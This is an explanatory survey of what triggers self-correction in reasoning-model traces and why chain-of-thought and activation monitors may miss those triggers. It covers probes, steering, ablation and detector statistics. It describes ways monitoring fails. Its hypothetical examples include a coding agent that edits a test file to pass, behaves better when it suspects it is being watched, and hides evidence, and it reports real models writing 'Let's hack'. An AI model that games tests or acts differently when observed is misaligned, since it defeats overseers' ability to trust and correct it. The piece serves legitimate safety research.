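# Hidden drivers of self-correction in AI reasoning traces, and what monitors miss

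## What a reasoning trace is, and how a monitor reads it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. This working is called the chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. In it, the model sets up the problem and calculates, and it often stops to check a step, retract one or abandon an approach. All of these are called self-correction. Safety researchers read the traces, or have other models read them, hoping to catch misbehaviour early. How well this works depends partly on whether the text shows what prompted a self-correction.

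In an invented example, a model has to calculate the total price of 17 boxes at 24 dollars each. It writes "17 × 24 = 398", continues with "so the whole order comes to", then stops mid-sentence and writes "Wait, 17 × 24 is 408". The correction is right, but what caused the model to write "Wait"?

### From a forward pass to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network over all the tokens so far is a forward pass, and it yields a probability for every token that could come next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. In each layer an attention block gathers information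 from the current and earlier positions, a feed-forward block processes the result, and both add their output to the vector already there. That running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer ℓ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

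The network computes many vectors along the way, called its activations or hidden states. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an 8-billion-parameter model that has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at every position.

After the last layer, L, the network rescales the vector at the final position (the LN below, for layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

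$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass over the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same model can write "Wait" in one run and continue without it in another.

Once the invented trace has reached "comes to", a forward pass gives "Wait" a probability, perhaps 0.3 or 0.02, and sampling then determines whether the word appears. The network computes that probability from the activations at the last position, so they necessarily hold some information about the coming correction. It is harder to tell how much earlier the signal was there. Attention lets the last position draw on the activations at every earlier one, including those at "398", so a sign of the error could have been present for the whole half-sentence.

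Researchers use the word "trigger" for the internal signal that raises the probability of a self-correction at a given point. In the example, several different causes could have produced exactly the same text. The network may have computed the product a second time in its activations and got a result that conflicted with 398. There may have been a more general signal of low confidence, not tied to any particular digit. Training may have left the model with a habit of writing "Wait" after almost any intermediate result, right or wrong, in which case it found the error only afterward, when it multiplied again. Or "Wait" may have had a low probability and been sampled by chance.

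Evidence suggests that models write "wait" both in response to errors and out of habit. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) took correct solution steps, made a copy with one arithmetic error added, and let models continue both versions. One version of the open model OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of the correct ones. The habit seems to come mostly from training data. In 18 training runs that started from models that did not use "wait" and used only reinforcement learning (which rewards correct final answers), accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of them. When 14 models that did not use "wait" were trained on other models' reasoning traces, 13 began using it.

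In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on five benchmarks. Their results suggest that a turn often leaves the answer unchanged. About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, and a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" followed at least half of the non-final proposals.

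Just before "Wait", a person with only the text can multiply and see that 398 is wrong, but cannot tell whether the model will correct itself. Someone with the next-token probabilities can see how likely "Wait" is at that one position. Someone with the activations can use the methods described below to examine earlier positions, and may or may not find a sign at "398" that the model will correct itself.

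### Labelling self-correction

Researchers have to identify these turns before they can study them, which is harder than it sounds. Backtracking means revising or retracting an earlier step, as in the invented trace. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) models reasoning as a sequence of states and defines a backtrack as a move from state i to an earlier state j, from which a different continuation can start. Verifying means checking a result without yet changing anything, for instance "let me check, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68". Abandoning an approach means giving up a whole line of work, such as dropping a guess-and-check search in favour of an equation. A failed check often leads straight to a retraction, so labellers need a rule for where the check ends and the backtrack begins. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs its judge model to count only the check as verification and the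 pivot after it as backtracking.

The papers define backtracking differently. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "backtracking" for switching to a new approach and classifies "Wait" as reflection. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts "wait" and "hmm" as backtracking. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) lists "alternatively" under both exploration and backtracking. Comparing backtracking rates from different papers therefore means little without first comparing their word lists.

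Matching keywords is the easiest way to label a trace. *ReflCtrl* (2025) uses a typical method. It splits the trace at blank lines, searches each piece for phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check", then tests the labels against a language model acting as judge. Some matches are false. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences their keywords matched, about 83% were real backtracking. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a hand check of 100 matches found that 94% were real, and the false ones included phrases like "let me rewrite".

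Neither figure includes the corrections that keywords miss. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked models from producing listed words, including "wait", "but" and "check". In one algebra problem, the model still rejected a false root and tested its solution against both original equations. A keyword counter could have found no corrections in that trace. The same word can also mark different kinds of reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is still reconsidering, from one that comes after, when it is mostly rechecking. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) calls its phrase count a "surface measure" and uses it only to compare conditions, which seems appropriate.

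A judge model gets definitions and a passage and returns a label, so it can in principle catch a correction that no keyword marks. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, Ward and colleagues' keywords had a precision of 63% (the share of hits that were correct) and a recall of 65% (the share of real cases found). But some of the disagreements were GPT-4o's errors, because it sometimes labelled real backtracking as "uncertainty estimation". Zhang and colleagues report better agreement, above 85% for every pair of labelling methods they compared. High agreement is easy to reach when the behaviour is rare, though. Fewer than 2% of sentences in Ward and colleagues' traces backtracked, so a labeller that never used the label would have matched a perfect one on more than 98% of them. Judges are also not always independent of keywords, since the judge's prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of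 Reasoning Models* (2026) lists "Wait" and "But" as signs to look for.

The most worrying case comes from Kou and colleagues, who had experts label 60 sentences from before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge model's labels correctly showed a rise. The sample is small, but a study that relied on the first judge would have reported the change in the wrong direction.

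### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. For the invented trace, they would collect hidden states from many positions half a sentence before a "Wait", and as many from places where no "Wait" follows. The probe learns one weight for each number in the vector, and the weighted sum gives a score. If the score separates the two groups on traces not used in training, information about the coming correction is present at that point. The model may not use that information, though, and the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies corrections, such as having just finished a calculation. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model in which a planted Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Their language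 probes still classified the text as English through much of the network, yet disrupting the activations at the key position in any of those layers stopped the switch.

Steering changes the activations during generation and looks at what happens to the behaviour. The usual way to find a direction to add is the difference of means. Collect positions that have some property (the set M⁺) and positions that lack it (M⁻), average the hidden states in each set, and subtract:

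$$v = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

Cheng and colleagues built such a direction for confidence. After each proposed answer, they appended a request for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then took 100 states with high ratings and 100 with low ones. During generation, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. If this changes how often "Wait" appears, and a random push of the same size does not, the direction can influence the correction. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide, but it comes from a network that has been altered. During normal generation, something else may produce the word.

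Ablation takes something away. To remove a direction w of length 1, Zhang and colleagues subtract from each hidden state its component along w:

$$h' = h - w\,(w^{\top}h)$$

Another variant, which Kulumba and colleagues use, replaces a single component's activation with its value from a run on corrupted input. Both variants test whether the behaviour depends on the part that was removed or replaced. In the example, one would remove a suspected error signal at "398" and see whether the model still writes "Wait" or goes on to bill the customer 398 dollars. If the model still corrects itself, the correction may have had a second route through the network. If it doesn't, the intervention may only have damaged the network. Kulumba and colleagues ran into this problem when disrupting the position that carried the French signal also made the model worse in general.

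### Scoring a detector

Probes and monitors give scores, and a threshold turns a score into an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. If "wait" is treated as an alarm for arithmetic errors, Kou and colleagues' figures give a true-positive rate of 73.7% and a false-positive rate of 25.4%. Lowering a threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either, so researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector gets 1, and a coin flip gets 0.5. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) tried to distinguish honest reasoning from reasoning where the prompt had hinted at the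 answer, by measuring how much the model's provisional answers moved backward. The AUROC was 0.520, too close to chance to be useful.

AUROC does not account for how common real cases are. If one step in ten contained an error, then at Kou and colleagues' rates only about a quarter of the "waits" would follow an error. The rest would be false alarms from the far more numerous correct steps. Misbehaviour in a deployed model is presumably much rarer than that.

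### What a monitor does

A CoT monitor is a person or, much more often, a model that reads the chain of thought to detect a property such as misbehaviour. An activation monitor reads hidden states instead, often with a probe. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe an automated CoT monitor that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious cases, which developers can then block, replace with a safer action or review more closely. They note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

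Developers want monitors to read traces because reasoning models can reveal a lot in them. OpenAI found that some models in training wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a task, and that a second language model could flag them. Korbak and colleagues attribute these open statements to training, which usually rewards the final answer and does not grade the trace, so the trace can contain plans that training would punish in an answer. They also argue that models must use the text to do sufficiently hard reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the trace worked far better than those that read only actions and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using trace monitoring as one layer of defence among several in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It judges that methods for reading a network's internals cannot yet replace trace monitoring.

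A monitor that reads the invented trace sees an error and its repair, and can let it pass. The reason the model changed course hardly matters there. But suppose a coding agent writes "I could edit the test file so it passes. Wait, better to fix the function." This looks like a good decision to the monitor, and it is reassuring if the "Wait" came from an internal signal that editing the test would be cheating. But if the signal was that someone might be watching, the decision is much less reassuring, because the same agent might edit the file when nothing suggests an observer. The text would be the same in both cases. This raises the questions of whether a trace shows why the model changed course, and whether it matters if it doesn't.

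## In what sense a signal can be missing from the text

The cause of a self-correction can be "hidden" in three senses. First, the network may have computed the correction before writing the word that announces it. This is as true of a comma as of "Wait", because a forward pass comes before every token. Second, someone who had read the text up to that point may have been unable to predict the correction. Third, the reason the text gives for the correction may not be the real one.

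A probe can test how early the network computed a turn, but a successful probe doesn't show that the text lacked the information. In the invented trace, any reader who does the multiplication can find the error at "398".

Testing the claim that turns can't be predicted from the text requires comparing a probe with a reader that has only the text. Both must predict turns at the same positions, in traces neither has seen before. The probe's accuracy alone does not test the claim, and neither does a comparison with a weak reader such as a keyword counter.

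To show that a model misreported its reason, an experimenter has to change the suspected cause and see what happens to the turn and to the stated reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. If adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt changes the model's answer from 30 to 32, and the model doesn't mention the line, then its written steps are not the reason it answered 32. Steering and ablation can also test a suspected cause, by changing it inside the network. If removing a suspected "someone is watching" signal makes the coding agent go ahead and edit the test file, then "better to fix the function" was at best part of the reason.

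A bare "Wait" gives no reason, so it can't give a false one. Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful explanation: the steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, they include every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. A bare "Wait" fails only the third requirement, and leaving out a cause is a much milder fault than making up a reason.

A turn can also be hidden in one of these senses but not in another. A monitor that can't multiply would not predict the correction of 398, yet the stated reason for the correction may be true. If a coding agent's prompt mentions an audit, a reader may well predict that the agent will leave the test file alone, even though its stated reason is false.

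### What activations add to the text

Once training has fixed the weights, the hidden state at position t is a fixed function of the tokens so far, including the prompt:

$$h_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The random draws affect the hidden states only through the tokens they produce. Someone with the full text, the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore rerun the network and recover every activation, apart from rounding differences. In that sense, no information in the activations is missing from the text.

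Information theory leads to the same place. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt and the trace with an ideal monitor that also reads activations. They prove a limit on how much more accurate the second can be:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}_{\text{activations}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text}} \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)}$$

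Here Y is the property to detect, X the prompt, Z_T the written trace and Z_L the activations. The term I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T) measures how much information the activations provide about Y beyond what the prompt and trace already provide. In an ordinary transformer, the prompt and trace determine the activations up to the end of the trace, so the term is zero and the ideal text monitor does as well as the ideal activation monitor.

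Of course, that ideal text monitor knows exactly how the model behaves after every possible text, and no real monitor does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure for readers with limits. Their example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. By the standard measure, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the messages hold a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. To an analyst who can't break the code they are worth nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

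$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The first quantity is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the reader sees X and uses the best predictor in V. Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The second quantity, usable information, is how much seeing X reduces that uncertainty compared with seeing nothing (∅). If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

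Suppose a turn follows exactly half of the positions in a test set. Without other information, the uncertainty is 1 bit per position. A text reader that is right 80% of the time, and assigns 80% probability to its guesses, reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so it extracts 0.28 bits. A probe that is right 90% of the time with matching confidence extracts 0.53 bits. For these two readers, the activations yielded 0.25 bits more than the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of this measure, which captures what one source adds for a reader who already has another. The conditional version is the right one for deciding whether a text monitor should also get activations.

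Under Shannon's measure, processing data can never add information about anything else. But processing can increase usable information, as decryption does in Xu and colleagues' example. Similarly, a forward pass uses a lot of computation to turn text into vectors, and a simple linear probe on those vectors may then detect a property that was hard to read from the text.

Whether a turn was predictable depends on the predictor. The best possible predictor is a copy of the model itself, which gives the exact probability of "Wait" as the next word when run over the same text. No other predictor can do better on average. Anwar and colleagues attribute a monitor's shortfall to a poor model of what the monitored system will output (the information gap) and poor judgment of that output (elicitation error). Using the monitored model as its own monitor removes the information gap completely. They expect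 elicitation error to be the bigger problem for current models, which are not very good at hiding messages in their traces.

A copy of the model can show that "Wait" has a probability of 0.3, but not whether the cause is an arithmetic mismatch, low confidence or habit. Identifying the cause takes experiments on the activations.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways trace monitoring can fail: the trace omits the needed information, the trace contains it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor misjudges a clear statement. A trigger is an activation pattern determined by the prompt and trace, so by the argument above they always contain the information that specifies it, though nobody can read it from them without running the network. The model's next step can be missing from the text entirely, because it depends on sampling draws that have not happened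 yet.

### When a random draw decides

Suppose the network gives "Wait" a 20% probability after the text "so the whole order comes to". In 100 runs from that text, about 20 will continue with "Wait" and 80 won't. The activations that produce this probability are identical in every run. They can explain why it was 20% rather than 2%, but nothing in the network explains why a particular run was one of the 20. No complete reason exists, so a model can't be faulted for failing to report one.

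The random draw also limits prediction. At that position, the best yes-or-no forecast is "no turn", which is wrong one time in five, and 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain however well the forecaster reads the activations. Probes trained on whether the word appeared are partly trained on sampling noise, so the word's probability would be a cleaner target. For interventions, too, a change in that probability over the same text is better evidence than a "Wait" that disappears in one run.

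Some software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. "Wait" at 20% would then appear only if every other token were less likely. But most of the traces that researchers study come from sampling, so the error itself may have come from a random draw. The network may have given 408 a probability of 90% and 398 a probability of 2%, and the draw picked 398. On the next pass, the network processes a text containing a number it would rarely have written. That mismatch could be enough to raise the probability of "Wait", without any special mechanism for detecting errors. This is only a possibility, but it would explain how a model can make a mistake and catch it a few words later.

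Once the model has sampled "Wait", it continues from that word. If it then writes "17 × 24 is 408", that statement is true and justifies the correction, but it may not be what caused the model to write "Wait". The model may have worked out the product only after sampling "Wait", when it had to write something to follow it.

Monitors that predict a final action from the trace face the same limit. Anwar and colleagues point out that even a perfect trace monitor has to average over every output that could still follow. This reduces accuracy little when the trace determines whether the output will have the monitored property, but a lot when many outputs remain possible and the property varies among them. In their example, a trace describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on a choice the model makes later, while writing the code.

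### What a model has to write down

The best argument that traces must be informative is based on the network's depth. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only as a token in the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before must pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. They add that models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do, so by default people can understand the text.

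Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this. They measure the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

operations long, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, so a long trace hardly deepens any single pass. The figure shouldn't be mistaken for thousands of reasoning steps, because these operations are tiny: just adding up 4,096 numbers takes a chain of 12.

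Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, the model may write it out anyway, but training can weaken this propensity. They consider monitoring that relies on the propensity useful but not robust.

They don't discuss what triggers a self-correction, so applying their argument to triggers is an inference. The argument seems to give much more reason to expect the content of a correction in the text than its cause. Setting up and solving a new equation takes many dependent steps, and the model will probably have to write some of them. Noticing that something is wrong may take very few. In the invented trace, 24 is divisible by 4, so the total must be too, and 398 is not. A check that small could easily fit into one forward pass. Kou and colleagues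 found that "wait" follows errors far more often than correct steps, which is compatible with an unwritten check. But they looked for the word within two sentences, so the model could have written a check first.

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent, which could recognize from a file name in a single pass that the task looks like a test. If it had to work this out from a dozen scattered clues, each of which makes sense only in light of the last, one pass might not be enough, and some intermediate results would then have to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues accept, though, that even on a hard task a trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. When a trigger is quick to compute, a monitor will find it in the text only if the model tends to mention such things.

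The limit on depth could also loosen. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of OpenAI's Astra reuses layers in a loop, which allows more serial computation before each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the total depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth has grown slowly across open models, but warned that designs that pass hidden states as well as tokens between steps could increase it enormously.

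Models of the same depth can also get better at reasoning without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. As this ability improves, more triggers, and perhaps more of the corrections, would fit into a single pass.

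### Latent reasoning or informative text

Some researchers go further and argue that the reasoning itself takes place mainly in the path of the hidden states. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares this view with two alternatives, that reasoning happens mainly in the written text or that extra computation helps whatever form it takes. Wang supports the hidden-state view with evidence that probes can sometimes detect whether an answer is correct before the model has finished writing its reasoning, and that steering a few internal features can improve accuracy without any written chain of thought.

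There is also good evidence for the extra-computation explanation, since on some tasks replacing written steps with meaningless filler tokens preserves much of the benefit. Wang replies that computation alone can't explain why particular internal states predict and alter the result.

Wang treats evidence from probes alone as suggestive and concedes that many steering studies did not hold the amount of computation constant. The conclusion is therefore a default assumption, which Wang would give up if well-controlled experiments repeatedly showed that editing the text has more effect than editing hidden states. That seems a fair reading of mixed evidence. It also fits the information argument, because the text determines the hidden states and so only interventions can show which of the two the reasoning depends on.

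Barez and colleagues argue that a transformer computes along many routes at once, while a text is sequential and can describe at most one of them. When asked for the square root of 144, a model may recall the fact, run a procedure and match the question to similar ones, all in parallel. If one route fails, another can take over. This helps explain why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged, and how models sometimes fix an error without mentioning it.

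A self-correcting "Wait" might come from a recomputed product, low confidence and habit together, and a sentence naming only the product would be true but incomplete. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence for parallel routes comes mostly from smaller models. Their concern about misplaced trust has more support. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and it classified 21.7% as building a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces are faithful.

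Those who defend reading traces dispute little of this. Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete. A monitor needs only some sign of misbehaviour, not a full account of the computation, and Barez and colleagues agree that monitoring can work on that basis. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation when tasks are hard enough. The Frontier Model Forum therefore expects trace monitoring to work best against harms that require complex reasoning, and to miss harms that don't. Wang also accepts that traces are most useful to monitors when the harmful behaviour needs explicit steps.

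Korbak and colleagues call it an open question how many serious harms need that much reasoning. An agent that plans to wait until nobody is watching, then edit the test file and hide the evidence, has a lot to keep track of, and much of that would probably end up in the text. A monitor could catch the plan even if the text didn't show what triggered it. An agent that behaves better whenever something looks like a test needs no plan, and its trace may contain nothing for a monitor to catch.

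## Probe studies: reading an upcoming correction from hidden states

If a network prepares a correction before any word in the trace signals it, a probe on earlier hidden states should be able to predict the correction. The most direct test is *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. The paper uses an automated pipeline to label the chunks of each trace that revise an earlier step, which make up 3 to 10% of all chunks. It then uses linear probes to detect whether the current chunk is backtracking and to predict whether a backtrack will start in the next step.

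Predicting the start of backtracking is more informative than detecting backtracking already under way. A chunk that already contains "Wait, that's wrong" can be identified from its text. Backtracking was also highly autocorrelated (one backtracking chunk tends to follow another), so even the rule "same as the last chunk" should detect ongoing backtracking fairly well. That rule can't predict a start, because the chunk before a start is by definition not backtracking.

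Features of the surface text reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. The probes did better on both tasks and detected up to 47% of starts at a 5% false-positive rate. These two measures can't be compared directly, but they can be roughly converted by assuming that the scores of real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.80 then corresponds to detecting about 32% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, and detecting 47% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. By this estimate, the probes have a real lead, but the surface features achieve much of the same performance.

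Predicting a turn one step ahead is also harder than finding it in the last forward pass before the word. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced the start of reflection layer by layer in models of the DeepSeek-R1 type. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to the vector at a middle layer to show which words already score highest there. They found layers with a roughly linear direction for how much thinking the model will do, followed by layers where turning-point cues emerge. This helps explain how "Wait" gets its probability, but some build-up across layers must precede every word, so it doesn't show that the turn was under way before that forward pass.

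### How many of the alarms would be real

Suppose that 1,000 chunks contain 50 backtracks, which is within the reported range. A probe with a true-positive rate of 0.47 flags about 24 of them and misses 26. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 48 of the 950 other chunks. Only about a third of the alarms are real. In general, with a share π of real cases, a true-positive rate T and a false-positive rate F, the precision is

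$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

The result depends heavily on π:

| Backtracks per 1,000 chunks | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 14 | 49 | 23% |
| 50 | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| 100 | 47 | 45 | 51% |

At 50 backtracks, a backtrack is still nearly seven times as likely when there is an alarm as at a random chunk. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2.5% without the probe missing any more real backtracks.

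The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It uses the best reported rate, 0.47. It also counts all 50 backtracking chunks as starts, although the autocorrelation implies that many continue an earlier backtrack. If half do, only 25 starts remain among the 950 positions where one could occur. The probe would then catch about 12 of them and raise 46 false alarms, for a precision of one in five.

Precision would also vary a lot between traces. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyzed 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote for 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Moderate and severe backtracks often came in bursts, and traces with wrong answers had more late bursts than traces with right ones. This clustering doesn't change the expected totals in the table, but almost all alarms would be false in a trace with few backtracks, while most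 might be real in a trace with many.

A probe could read the network perfectly and still have a precision of one third. This would happen if the network gave a one-in-three chance of a turn at every flagged chunk, because random sampling determines whether the turn occurs. Intermediate probabilities may well be common. *Oops, Wait* measured how likely DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was to write "Wait" as the first word after a paragraph break, and found an average of 15% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 26% in traces that didn't.

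### What the signal could be about

The trigger for self-correction may be a signal that the current answer is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is correct. They cut traces into chunks at paragraphs with words such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the answer in each chunk. They trained a small probe on the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school mathematics, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, it exceeded 0.9.

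The probe's scores were mostly well calibrated, so answers it rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. But it did not always transfer to other tasks. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, which is close to chance. Anyone using the probe for monitoring would need to check that the monitored traces resemble its training data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also probed positions partway through a chunk, before the model had written the answer. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer and was 14% lower a tenth of the way in. About 77% of the answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would have scored about as well as the peak. The AUROC, which such guessing doesn't raise, also rose toward the answer, so there does seem to be an early signal, though its strength is hard to judge from accuracy alone.

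The data also suggest that this signal does not trigger most turns. The traces were split so that nearly every chunk except the last one in a trace ends just before a paragraph with a turning word. About three quarters of the answers before those paragraphs were already correct. An error signal could therefore explain most of the turns only if it were usually mistaken, which does not match the probe results. Habit, or a rule such as "check any answer once", fits better. The study can't settle this because it has almost no answers that the model left unchecked for comparison.

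*Oops, Wait* gives another reason to expect that "wait" has several triggers. The experimenters cut a trace short at successive points, asked the model for its answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct one. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability often jumped suddenly instead of climbing steadily, with "wait" used to reconsider before the largest jump and to recheck after it.

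The value of a "wait" before the jump also depended on training. The distilled DeepSeek model was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, built on the same base model, was trained on about 1,000. In the DeepSeek model, a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a large gain in the answer's probability as in s1.1-32B. With fewer examples, s1.1-32B apparently learned to write "wait" better than it learned when to write it. These findings are all correlational. A live monitor couldn't use the method, because finding the jump requires the correct answer and the whole trace.

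A probe trained on every "wait" learns from both routine checks and reactions to detected mistakes. It could score well by recognizing that the model has just finished an answer, which is when it usually checks, and still be useless for spotting the rarer moments when the model has detected a mistake. Scoring the probe separately on turns that follow right and wrong answers would show which it had learned.

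### Comparing probes with better readers

The main weakness of many probe studies is the text-based baseline they compare the probe with. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports one of the widest gaps between the two. David had two 8-billion-parameter models solve 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The baseline combined the length of the text so far with the entropy of the next token, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. Its AUROC was 0.59 after eight tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe's at the same point.

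Four tokens into a trace, there is hardly any reasoning, but the hidden state already contains information about the question, which reveals a lot about difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Given those rates, a predictor given only whether a problem is in the easy or hard half would get an AUROC of about 0.77. Entropy and length contain almost no information about the question, so the probe was bound to outperform them. The probe's AUROC within each half is a better measure of what it adds. It was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, well above chance, but someone reading only the question might do as well.

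David also stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. Reasoning models often need far more tokens than that. The probe may have partly predicted whether the model would reach the limit, which again depends on how difficult the question is.

The gap narrows with a stronger text baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also used a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct, testing the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on hard mathematics. They compared the probe with a classifier built from many small decision trees, which used eleven features of the text, including how often the trace verified or backtracked, where the answer appeared, and the number and length of its sentences. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes, and the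 text classifier reached 0.78 and 0.77.

Before running the comparison, the researchers decided that a probe would have to beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The probe fell short. Adding it to the text classifier did improve the classifier's results, so the probe wasn't merely repeating the classifier's eleven features. But none of those features captures whether any line of the mathematics is right, so beating them would not show that a probe can beat a capable model reading the same text.

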